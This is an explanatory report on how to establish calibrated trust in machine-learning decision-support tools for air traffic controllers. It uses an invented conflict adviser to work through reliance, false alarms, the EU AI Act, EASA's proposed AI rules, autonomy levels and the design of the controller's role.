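# Assuring Trust in AI Decision-Support Tools for Air Traffic Control and Other Safety-Critical Operations

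## What trust in a decision-support tool means in air traffic control

A decision-support tool is software that informs or recommends a decision that a human operator makes. Air traffic controllers already use such tools, most of which identify a problem and leave the controller to solve it. Developers are now building versions, many of them using machine learning, that also recommend what to do. The controller remains responsible for the outcome. Before such a tool enters service, someone has to show that its advice is good enough for the job and that controllers accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. People tend to use the word "trust" for both the quality of the software's advice and the way controllers respond to it, although these are different things.

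### The controller's task

En route controllers handle aircraft between airports, as they climb to cruising level, cruise and descend. The organisation that runs air traffic control in an airspace, such as NATS in the UK, divides it into sectors, which are blocks with horizontal and vertical boundaries. Controllers must train and qualify for a particular sector before they may work it (Procter and Rouncefield, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, 2026). One controller instructs the aircraft in the sector while a colleague, the planner, helps to arrange how traffic passes to and from neighbouring sectors. The controller's instructions, such as to fly a heading or to climb or descend to a level, are called clearances.

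*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course at NATS's training college, where trainees control simulated traffic in an invented sector called Medway. Aircraft there must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so two aircraft are in conflict only when their paths threaten to break both minimums at once. Beyond meeting these minimums, trainees learn a fail-safe method, in which each clearance should keep aircraft apart even if the controller never issues another. For example, a controller might tell a climbing aircraft to stop 1,000 feet below crossing traffic, which keeps the two apart even if the radio then fails. If the controller instead clears it to climb through that traffic's level and plans to turn it later, a radio failure could leave the two in conflict.

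Controllers also have to do more than keep aircraft separated. For every aircraft leaving the sector, they agree a transfer point and level with the neighbouring sector and must deliver the aircraft as agreed. A turn that removes a conflict can break that agreement or send the aircraft into another controller's airspace. Good advice has to take all of this into account, so recognising it takes more than checking the distance between aircraft on a radar screen.

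### What today's tools do and do not suggest

iFACTS, in use since 2011 at NATS's Swanwick centre, is a fair example of current practice. NATS's *automation and atc* (2015) lists its two main functions as medium-term conflict detection and conformance monitoring. The software projects the path of each flight, up to 18 minutes ahead according to NATS (2017), so that controllers can see conflicts early, and it warns them when an aircraft strays from its clearance. A controller who is thinking of a new level can also call up a picture of the conflicts it might cause before saying anything to the pilot, as FlightGlobal reported when Swanwick was preparing to introduce the system. The idea being tested is still the controller's own.

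Carvell and colleagues also say that tools in general identify conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting actions. However, in March 2024 EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which handles upper airspace over part of north-west Europe, introduced a tool called LORD that displays the whole range of safe and unsafe actions, from which the controller picks (TU Delft, 2024). Maastricht's planned next system, described in EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, would propose the best solutions and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. Software that recommends a particular resolution is also being tested elsewhere. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a simulator test in which eight experienced controllers worked with conflict detection alone, with added advice from a model trained on controllers'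 decisions, and with added advice based on expert judgment. The organisers thought it too early to give results.

SMART, a much more visible American project, makes suggestions to traffic managers, the staff who plan routes and schedules across the whole airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration launched the $875 million system in September 2026. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart, as the head of the company building SMART stressed in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). The aim is to cut delays, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Traffic managers have time to reconsider a poor suggestion about next week's schedule, while a controller given a poor heading may have only a few minutes.

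### An example adviser, and two ways it can do harm

A specific example makes trust easier to reason about. The adviser used here is invented, as are all its numbers. It uses radar positions, flight plans, the clearances already given, the wind forecast, typical performance figures for each aircraft type and the agreements with neighbouring sectors. When it predicts a conflict, it highlights the two aircraft and shows the controller the time remaining and a single advisory, a heading or level for one of them. The controller can accept, change or reject the advisory. The pilot receives no instruction until the controller gives the clearance.

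The controller may accept an advisory that is wrong. Suppose aircraft A is at flight level 330 (roughly 33,000 feet) and must leave the sector at 360, while aircraft B crosses its path at 350. The tool recommends that A climb to 360 at once. It assumes the usual mass for the aircraft type and predicts a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, so A should reach 360 after two minutes, half a minute before the two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other. But A is heavily loaded and climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute. When the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles, A is at 355, only 500 feet above B, and separation is lost. A controller using the fail-safe method would have held A at 340 until the two had passed.

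Although the example is invented, real tools have this weakness. NATS acknowledges that its controllers' tools estimate mass and speed from the aircraft type, which makes the predicted paths uncertain, but says that the tools allow for this when they classify conflicts. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy write in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* that traditional conflict detection, by contrast, usually treats each predicted path as exact.

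The controller may also ignore an advisory that is right. For example, two aircraft at the same level are flying straight at each other, each at 480 knots. Six minutes before they would meet, a turn of about 6 degrees by one of them is enough to keep them 5 nautical miles apart. At two minutes the turn has to be about 18 degrees, and at one minute about 36, even assuming an airliner could turn instantly. The tool recommends the small early turn, but the controller is busy with a problem on the other side of the sector and puts it off until the conflict has become an emergency.

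### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, the standard review of the subject, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. The definition includes uncertainty and vulnerability because a controller who could check every advisory instantly and without effort would not need to trust the tool.

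Other researchers define trust as a willingness to put oneself at risk, or as the state of being at risk. Lee and See define it as an attitude because what people do with a machine depends not only on how they feel about it but also on factors such as workload, confidence in their own skill and the time available. A controller may accept a heading from a tool she distrusts because she has no time to work out another, or she may trust the tool completely and not get round to reading its advisory. Reliance refers to her behaviour, and anyone who treats it as a direct measure of trust will mistake the effects of workload for a change in trust.

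Trustworthiness is the extent to which a tool performs as claimed within its stated limits, regardless of how anyone feels about it. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a EUROCONTROL review, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) distinguish reliability, a property of the automation, from trust, a property of the human. They aim to avoid both mistrust and complacency.

Lee and See's central argument is that trust in automation should match its capability, which they call calibration. People who trust a tool too much tend to rely on it when they should not, while those who trust it too little miss out on its help. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the tool's actual reliability in the situation at hand.

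A controller's trust can match a tool's average reliability and still be wrong for particular tasks. Suppose the example adviser gives 1,000 advisories and 950 are right. Of the 800 that concern aircraft in level flight, only 8 are wrong, but of the 200 that concern climbing or descending aircraft, 42 are wrong. A controller who thinks of the tool as "95% right" is correct about the average. But she trusts it too little in level flight, where it is right 99% of the time, and far too much in climbs and descents, where it is right 79% of the time. She lacks what Lee and See call specificity, meaning trust in a particular function, or at a particular moment, instead of in the system as a whole. They also use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The UK controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield observed and interviewed seem to have something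 like specificity with their present tools, because they learn the awkward cases in which a tool needs checking and compare it with other tools when in doubt.

Trust also depends on past experience with a tool. People who distrust a tool tend not to use it, so they see little of what it can do and their trust does not grow. Faults lower trust over time, and it recovers slowly. In one set of experiments that Lee and See review, an equation that included this inertia accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. No single level of reliability is enough to maintain trust in every case. Estimates of the level below which trust falls sharply range from 90% down to 60%, depending on the system and the setting.

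### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field the terms misuse, disuse and abuse for what goes wrong with automation. They define use as the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted aground when its automated navigation system failed and the crew did not step in, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Abuse is the fault of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. For example, a service provider that gives each controller more traffic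 because a decision-support tool is there to help also takes away the time for checking the tool.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a well-made tool can produce many of them because real conflicts are rare. Suppose software monitors 1,010 pairs of aircraft, 10 of which are going to lose separation. If it catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 2% of the 1,000 harmless pairs, it produces 29 alerts, of which 20, or 69%, are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites earlier work putting the chance that an alert is false at well over half in some air traffic conflict-detection systems. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) suggests that controllers may come to disregard the short-term alert for imminent loss of separation, a standard alarm in control centres, if it often goes off falsely.

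### Why more trust is not the aim

Every advisory is either right or wrong, and the controller either accepts or rejects it. (For now, an advisory that the controller changes can count as rejected.) For the example adviser, an advisory is right if following it would keep all aircraft separated and honour the agreements with neighbouring sectors. At first, controllers accept 90% of the right advisories and 40% of the wrong ones. After the service provider campaigns to raise trust in the tool, they accept 98% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The table gives the invented results per 1,000 advisories before and after the campaign.

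| | Controller accepts | Controller rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisory right (950)** | Good advice taken: 855 before, 931 after | Under-reliance: 95 before, 19 after |
| **Advisory wrong (50)** | Over-reliance: 20 before, 40 after | Error caught: 30 before, 10 after |

The campaign doubled the number of wrong advisories that controllers act on. A manager could still easily call it a success, because acceptance rose from 87.5% to 97.1% and correct decisions (good advice accepted plus errors caught) rose from 885 to 941. Controllers now make 76 fewer needless rejections but accept 20 more errors. This is an improvement only if an accepted error does less than 3.8 times as much harm as a needless rejection, and it almost certainly does more than that. A controller who rejects good advice usually has a safe plan of her own and loses a little time, whereas accepting bad advice may lead to a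 loss of separation.

A campaign to lower trust would only reverse the same trade-off. A helpful change would move the two rows of the table in opposite directions. Teaching controllers to check advisories for climbing or descending aircraft and accept the others more readily could do this, since 42 of the adviser's 50 errors concern climbing or descending aircraft.

### Two bodies of evidence

The most dangerous cell of the table depends on two quantities. The share of all advisories that are both wrong and accepted is

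share wrong × share of wrong advisories accepted.

For the example adviser before the campaign, this is 5% × 40%, or 2%. The 5% can be measured by testing the software, but the 40% can only be measured by observing people using the tool. Evidence about those people, such as how confident or careful they are, can't show how often the software is wrong.

The two figures are probably linked, so measuring them separately and multiplying them may mislead. Suppose the developer halves the error rate to 2.5%, and controllers, who now seldom meet an error, check less and accept 80% of the wrong advisories. The product is still 2%. Lee and See review experiments in which people with several tasks and highly reliable automation tended to miss its failures, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Repeat experiments, one with experienced pilots and another with rare faults,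 found the same pattern. These experiments did not test controllers weighing advisories, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown, but it would be rash to assume that acceptance figures from one version of a tool hold for the next.

Developers often answer such worries by pointing to the human in charge. "The machine never makes a decision," the head of SMART's developer told KUNR. This establishes who is responsible, but it is little evidence that the tool is safe, because a human check removes only the errors that the human catches. In the example, the human catches 60% of errors before the campaign and 20% after.

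A better argument on the other side is that a good enough tool deserves acceptance even though it will sometimes be wrong. Lee and See take this argument seriously. Checking the tool's advice takes attention, and some researchers they cite would let automation make the final decision when time is very short. Whether the argument holds for a given tool depends on how often controllers make mistakes without it, so trials need to include controllers working unaided.

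The developer first identifies the rules that apply, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's levels for classifying AI by how much it decides, and then defines the tool's task and the controller's role. Software testing comes next. Researchers then choose measures of trust and reliance, such as questionnaires, run simulator trials with qualified controllers, and observe controllers at work to check whether the findings hold outside the simulator. Finally, the service provider presents its case for approval and monitors the tool in service.

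## Finding the rules that apply and what evidence they ask for

In the European Union, developers of AI tools for air traffic controllers must already follow binding rules that apply to any change in an air traffic control system, with or without AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also drafted rules specific to AI, which were still proposals in September 2026. Waiting for the final text would be a mistake because some of the evidence, such as a record of where the training data came from, is hard to reconstruct once the tool is finished.

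### How the AI Act reaches air traffic control

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, cover areas including risk management, data, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Many manufacturers will have to meet them directly, but they apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the aviation Basic Regulation, the law on which the EU's detailed aviation safety rules are based. The European Commission must now take the high-risk requirements into account whenever it writes such rules for AI systems that are safety components. Developers must then satisfy the resulting aviation rules.

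"Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so the Commission can fit the requirements to an industry that already has its own certification methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), written while the Act was still a proposal, anticipated this route for the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones.

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the same duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, lawmakers regarded this as a technical correction and did not change aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures. Two of the seven articles concern air traffic controllers and the organisations that train them, so future rules on controller training will also have to reflect the Act where they deal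 with AI safety components.

As adopted in 2024, the Act counts a component as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The hypothetical adviser almost certainly qualifies on both grounds, because its purpose is to keep aircraft apart and a wrong heading could bring them dangerously close.

### What the Act asks for on transparency and oversight

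Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the people who deploy it to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create a risk, and the arrangements for human oversight. For the example adviser, a single accuracy figure of 95% would comply poorly with the spirit of this article, because controllers need separate figures for level flight and for climbs and descents, where it makes most of its errors.

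Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act specifically mentions systems that provide recommendations for a human to decide on, as decision-support tools do.

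This provision's weakness is that awareness is easy to show and may change little. A service provider can give every controller an hour's lesson on automation bias and keep the attendance sheets. In the invented example, controllers accepted 40% of the adviser's wrong advisories before the campaign to raise trust, and a lesson might not change that rate. Neither article sets a maximum for it. The law identifies the right problem but leaves aviation regulators to decide what evidence would show that a developer has dealt with it.

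### EASA's proposed specifications

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, which is a draft issued for comment. According to the title listed in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the draft contains three kinds of text. Detailed specifications state what an applicant must achieve. Acceptable means of compliance describe a way of achieving it that EASA will recognise, although an applicant may propose another. Guidance material provides further explanation. EASA presents the draft as its response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and wants to extend the framework to other parts of aviation later.

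The proposal covers only data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. At Level 1 the human decides and acts with the AI's support, and at Level 2 the AI may also select and carry out actions under human oversight. Data-driven here means supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning a model learns from examples with known answers, such as past conflicts paired with the headings that controllers gave. In unsupervised learning it looks for patterns without being given answers. This first draft doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model might practise on simulated traffic and be rewarded for keeping aircraft apart, so developers using that method would need to look beyond it.

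Most of the NPA's proposed requirements fall under AI assurance, meaning evidence that the system works reliably in the conditions declared for it. According to EASA's account, quoted in Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, the applicant must define the operational domain and show that the training, validation and testing data represent it. The data sets must be independent of one another and traceable to their origin. Regulatory staff at the training company CAE add that a risk assessment covering both ordinary failures and hazards specific to AI must come before any request for authorisation. Once the tool is in service, the organisation must track measurable indicators of its performance and keep records.

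EASA also bars safety-related systems from learning while in operation. The developer can retrain the model offline and introduce the new version as a documented change. This rule matters for trust because controllers learn from experience where a tool is weak, and that knowledge would go out of date without warning if the model changed from week to week. Even with the rule, each new version can still shift errors to places where controllers don't expect them.

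On human factors, the draft calls for explanations and a design that let operators understand the system's limits and step in safely. The ethical requirements overlap with these. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists ethical objectives covering privacy, unfair bias, gaps in competence and the risk that staff lose their skills. A note on the slides moves over-reliance from ethics to human factors. That seems the right place for it, since an ethics review can identify over-reliance as a possible problem, but measuring it requires an experiment with controllers.

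The consultation ran for three months, into February 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). It was the first of two stages. The specifications are general, and EASA told Halldale that a second NPA, planned for 2026, will link them to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. The second NPA matters more for air traffic control than the first, because until that link exists, no air traffic regulation requires anyone to meet the specifications. An EASA overview (2026), presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, lists the first NPA among recent work but mentions neither a second one nor a final decision.

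Meanwhile, the ordinary rules apply. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires a service provider to assess the safety of a change to its systems before introducing it, and the national authority can choose to review that assessment. Rules from 2023 require an EASA certificate for equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft. EASA listed these regulations, and the one on controller licences, among those its work on AI would affect. A developer who brought the example adviser to market today would have to go through these procedures and agree with the authorities on how to treat the trained model inside it.

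### The guidance behind the proposal

EASA has published its thinking on that question in a series of Concept Papers. The first, in December 2021, covered Level 1 machine learning, and Issue 02, in March 2024, added Level 2. In the foreword of Issue 02, EASA cautions that the objectives are not yet definitive guidance, but allows applicants to use them to prepare for approval until formal rules arrive. Two of that paper's worked examples come from air traffic management, and one of them uses AI to predict climb and descent rates, which the example adviser got wrong.

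Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last Concept Paper planned under the current roadmap. It adds Level 3, at which the human may be remote or absent, and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and stored knowledge. A developer using reinforcement learning to resolve conflicts can therefore find draft objectives in it, but they have even less legal standing than the NPA.

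The framework has four parts, which EASA calls building blocks:

- **Trustworthiness analysis** describes the application and classifies it, then assesses its safety, security and ethics. The developer of the example adviser would set down here what the tool does and what could happen if a controller followed a bad heading.
- **AI assurance** covers the data and the training process as well as the finished software. EASA calls its core learning assurance, the planned actions that show a trained model meets its requirements and works on unseen data.
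- **Human factors** deals with explanations, teamwork between human and AI, and the handling of errors and failures.
- **Safety risk mitigation** accepts that some uncertainty about a trained model will remain and asks what else limits the damage.

The last of these can be simple. Suppose the invented adviser passes every proposed climb to a small conventional program, which recalculates it at a cautious 1,000 feet a minute. In the earlier example, the program would find that aircraft A passes too close above aircraft B and would withhold the advisory. The check will also block some climbs that would have been safe, and the developer has to count those too, because each one is useful advice lost.

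### Levels of AI and levels of assurance

The September overview sets out EASA's four levels of AI system, from 0 to 3, based on how much the system decides and does. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, gives the sub-levels in the Halldale article. The air traffic examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in air traffic control |
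|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no user interaction and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded flights overnight for traffic statistics |
| 1A | Assists a human with information | Highlights two aircraft that may come into conflict |
| 1B | Assists a human in making a decision | Recommends a heading, which the controller may give to the pilot |
| 2A | Cooperates with a human and carries out some actions automatically | Sends a heading to the aircraft at the controller's direction |
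| 2B | Collaborates with a human on a shared task | Divides the conflicts in a sector with the controller and adjusts the division as traffic changes |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a human can override it | Resolves conflicts at night with a controller on call |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and no human can override it | Resolves conflicts with nobody able to step in |

The difference between 2A and 2B is the hardest to apply. In cooperation (2A), the AI carries out a task the human has assigned as part of the human's plan. Collaboration (2B) requires the human and the AI to share an understanding of the situation and work out together what to do, so the AI may suggest a different plan.

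These levels measure authority but not the harm a failure could do. Aviation has long accounted for harm through assurance levels, which require more evidence for software whose failure would be worse. ED-153, a European guideline for air traffic software, has four such levels, with 1 the strictest. Software on board aircraft has five, from A to E. At stricter levels, the developer has to do more checking and have more of it done by people who didn't write the software. Much of this checking involves tracing each line of code back to a requirement, which works badly for a trained model because its behaviour comes mainly from data. Learning assurance is EASA's attempt to solve this problem.

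A tool can rank low on one scale and high on the other. A Level 1 tool that advises on imminent conflicts may be far more dangerous than a Level 2 tool that automatically assigns parking stands. EASA told Halldale that it first classifies a system by its authority, then uses its safety impact to adjust the assurance required.

It also limits the safety impact it will accept. Issue 02 at first admitted machine learning only at the less critical assurance levels. The NPA keeps a restriction of this kind, which EASA describes as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". This may be the most important part of the framework for the developer of a conflict-resolution tool, because if the safety assessment puts the trained model above the limit, the model can't be approved under the first set of rules, however good its test results are.

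### Classifying the example adviser

The developer first checks which AI technique the tool uses. If the hypothetical adviser chooses headings and levels using a supervised model trained on recorded traffic, and the developer freezes that model before it enters service, the adviser falls within the technical scope of the NPA.

The next step is to determine the tool's level. The adviser highlights pairs of aircraft, which is a Level 1A function, and recommends a solution, which is a Level 1B function. The higher function sets the level for the whole tool. The tool stays at Level 1B because nothing reaches the pilot until the controller gives a clearance.

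The assurance level depends on what a wrong advisory can lead to, and how often. Before the campaign, controllers accepted 20 wrong advisories per 1,000 issued. In a sector that receives 20 advisories an hour, that is 20 accepted errors every 50 hours. Some would merely break an agreement with a neighbouring sector, but if even one in 100 led to a loss of separation, the sector would have one every 250 hours, which no service provider could accept. Despite its Level 1B label, the invented adviser needs fewer errors, better detection of them by controllers, or further protection such as the climb check.

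Having a controller check every advisory doesn't by itself exempt a developer from the stricter requirements. EASA makes a related allowance for AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its use, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool does need qualification. The controllers' checks in the example don't meet this standard. They catch 30 of the 50 errors, so the verification isn't full, and the controllers may judge an advisory from the same predicted flight paths that misled the adviser, in which case it isn't independent either. The same overview warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

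The developer could split the tool so that it offers solutions only when a conflict is at least five minutes away and just highlights closer conflicts. The controller would then have time to recover from a bad heading. The developer could argue for a lower assurance level on that basis, but would have to show that controllers do recover in the time available.

### If the tool sends the clearance itself

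If an accepted advisory goes straight to the aircraft as a data message, the controller still makes the decision, but the system carries it out. EASA describes Level 2 as AI "performing automatic decisions or actions under human oversight", so on a plain reading the tool has moved to Level 2A.

The developer could reasonably dispute this at an early meeting with the authority. Controllers already send clearances by data link at the press of a button, and that function is not classed as AI. If conventional software only transmits the heading that the controller has approved, the AI's part ended with the recommendation. But it would be unwise for the project to depend on the authority agreeing, because automatic sending creates new ways to fail however the function is classified.

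One of them is delay. In the earlier head-on example, a turn of 6 degrees is enough when the aircraft are six minutes apart. If the controller accepts that advisory four minutes later and the system transmits it unchanged, the aircraft pass about 1.7 nautical miles apart instead of 5. A controller who has to speak the clearance at least looks at the pair again and may notice that the turn is too small. When the clearance is sent automatically, the software has to recalculate or withdraw an old advisory, and the developer has to prove that it does so every time. The evidence must also cover messages sent to the wrong aircraft and pilots who reply that they can't comply.

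Another small change to the design, sending each advisory after 30 seconds unless the controller stops it, has a larger effect. The tool is now clearly Level 2, because the AI's choice takes effect by default. Suppose that busy controllers never respond to 5 of the adviser's 50 wrong advisories. Under the original design, those 5 count as rejected and do no harm. Under the new one, they go to the aircraft, and the number of errors that reach pilots rises from 20 to 25 per 1,000 advisories, even though the model is no worse and the controllers are just as careful. The developers of ARGOS, the system planned at Maastricht, will have to settle such questions with real traffic in mind.

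### The pilots' objection

Some would prefer that regulators not allow Level 2 at all. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), which represent pilots, argue in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) that AI should support pilots and never replace them, with humans in full control of all operations. They also call for calibrated trust and for training that preserves pilots' core skills.

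ECA goes further in its remarks to Halldale. It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that might be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Its demand for full certification includes air traffic control. The example adviser is compatible with this position in its original form, but not in the version that acts after 30 seconds of silence.

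EASA replies in the same article that low-risk applications can move ahead more quickly while the most critical uses face stronger safeguards, and that the limits on criticality and on learning in service keep the early steps manageable. This answers the worry about haste but not the objection of principle, because including a Level 2 in the framework means EASA expects AI to take some actions one day. ECA's case is strongest where human oversight would be mainly nominal, as it would for a controller with 30 seconds to veto each of several advisories. It is weaker for actions that are easy to reverse, where requiring a human decision each time may take attention that the controller needs elsewhere.

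The two sides also differ over how explainable a tool must be. ECA considers a "black box" unsuitable if people can't understand or trace its inputs, processing and decisions. EASA asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context. A large neural network might satisfy EASA if controllers know when it is reliable and can see which aircraft and constraints shaped its advisory. It might still fail ECA's test because nobody can follow its calculations. If regulators adopted ECA's standard, developers would have to use simpler models or rule-based methods for much of this work. EASA noted in Issue 02 that aviation's safety standards were already pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI.

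ECA also warns of a more practical danger, that a system at the edge of its operational domain may stop answering, or may invent a solution without telling the user. EASA's draft directly addresses behaviour outside the domain, so the two organisations disagree little here. For the example adviser, both would want evidence that it withholds advice, and tells the controller why, when traffic is unlike anything in its training data.

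### Britain and the United States

The AI Act and EASA's specifications don't bind NATS in its British operations, because the United Kingdom has left the EU, but the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has borrowed from EASA. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* concerns machine learning in aircraft. A special condition is an extra requirement that a regulator imposes when a design has a feature that existing rules did not foresee. The CAA's text uses an earlier version of EASA's four building blocks, which had a separate block for explainability where the current version has one for human factors. The special condition doesn't govern tools for controllers, but a developer who has prepared evidence along EASA's lines could expect the CAA to be familiar with the approach.

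The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, which has no counterpart to EASA's levels. The FAA mainly distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, and it prefers to introduce AI gradually through its existing safety processes. The FAA also runs American air traffic control, so the agency that approves a controller's tool is in effect also its customer, although separate offices handle the two jobs. American developers have less AI-specific text to follow than European ones. This gives them more freedom but also more uncertainty, because they and the FAA have to settle case by case much of what EASA is trying to write down in advance.

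### From rules to evidence

EASA's September overview lists questions for early talks between an authority and an applicant. The questions are the clearest short guide to what a developer should be ready to show, though they aren't legal requirements. The table applies them to the example adviser.

| Area of EASA's questions | Evidence for the example adviser |
|---|---|
| Intended function and context | A statement of what it recommends, in which sectors, traffic and weather, and what controllers must not use it for |
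| Safety impact | Test results for normal, abnormal and rare situations, each tied to a hazard in the safety assessment |
| AI assurance | The origin of the recorded traffic, how well it covers heavy climbing aircraft, and error rates on traffic that the model has never seen |
| Human role | The shares of wrong advisories accepted and right ones rejected, including when controllers are busy |
| Monitoring in service | Error and acceptance rates over time, with thresholds that trigger an investigation |
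| The authority's access | Records and test data that it can inspect, and a list of what needs an independent assessor |

The row on the human role is more demanding than EASA's question, which is whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A developer could answer that question with a written description and the opinions of a few experienced controllers. The two shares are better evidence because they would show when a role that looks realistic on paper fails under heavy workload.

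*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA sets objectives for developers but gives no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA has sponsored a research project on this problem, MLEAP, which studied how to judge whether data are complete and representative and whether a model is robust. For now, the applicant has to propose a method and persuade the authority to accept it.

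For the example adviser, the argument would probably start with the climbing aircraft. Radar recordings don't include an aircraft's mass, so a data set could match the sector's mix of aircraft types and still contain few heavily loaded ones. The developer would have to obtain mass data from airlines, estimate mass from observed climb rates, or exclude steep climbs through occupied levels from the operational domain. EASA recommends informal technical meetings before an application, and this choice is a good reason to hold one because it determines what data to collect and what the developer may promise users.

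## Defining the tool's task, the controller's role and the explanations shown

Before anyone trains a model, the developer has to decide what the tool is for, where it works, who acts on its advice and how quickly. These decisions settle much of what controllers will be asked to trust. EASA wants them written down in a concept of operations, a document that describes how people will work with the tool both in normal traffic and when the tool performs badly. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper gives detailed objectives for this, but the binding rules are less detailed. The safety assessment under Regulation (EU) 2017/373 has to cover the people and procedures that a change affects, but EASA points out that the regulation has no human factors requirements for the design of the equipment.

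### What the tool is for, and for whom

Under Issue 02, the applicant begins by listing the users, their responsibilities and their expected training. For the example adviser (invented, like all its numbers), the list has at least three entries. The controller who talks to the aircraft receives the advisories. The planner needs to see any advisory that would change a level already agreed with the next sector. The control-room supervisor does not need individual headings but must know whether the tool is working before deciding whether to split a busy sector in two. If an advisory appears on both controllers' screens, the applicant must also state which of them may accept it, because otherwise each may leave it to the other.

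The applicant then describes the task. "Helps controllers to resolve conflicts" is too vague to test. A better statement would specify that the adviser proposes one heading or level for one aircraft in each predicted conflict, and that the controller makes the decision. It should also specify what people should not use the tool for, a question on EASA's list for authorities, because users find uses that the developer never intended. For example, a controller who has worked out her own plan may take the adviser's silence about it as confirmation that the plan is safe, although nobody has tested the tool for checking controllers' plans. The developer must either test that use or warn against it in training.

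### The operational domain and how the tool signals that it has left it

EASA expects the applicant to say where one limit of the operational domain depends on another. The example adviser might cope with 25 aircraft in calm weather but only 18 when pilots are turning to avoid thunderstorms. EASA also wants the tool to monitor whether conditions are still within the domain and whether confidence in its output is high enough. The user must learn of unsafe conditions in time to act, and her training must cover how to respond.

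The most dangerous way to signal the limit is to stop giving advice, because an empty screen could mean either that the adviser has found no conflicts or that it can no longer look for them, and the controller will probably assume the first. The adviser therefore needs a visible mark for "not assessed", both for a single pair of aircraft and for the whole sector. If the limit is 25 aircraft and traffic wavers between 24 and 26, the adviser would also stop and restart every few minutes. To prevent this, the designers could have it stop above 25 and resume only when traffic falls below 22.

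A limit on traffic, however, means that the controller loses the tool just as she becomes busiest. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, warns that working with AI may bring quiet periods followed by intense ones, especially if the AI suddenly stops functioning. The concept of operations should therefore specify what the supervisor does before the limit is reached, such as opening a second sector at 22 aircraft.

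Monitoring also misses some errors. The heavily loaded aircraft that climbed too slowly in the earlier example was of a familiar type, flying in ordinary weather and traffic. The adviser has no information about mass, so a check on its inputs would have shown nothing unusual. If the developer neither excludes such climbs nor adds the separate climb check, the controller needs a way to catch such errors herself.

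### Who decides and who acts

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At Level 1B the human is meant to have full authority, but small design details can take some of it away.

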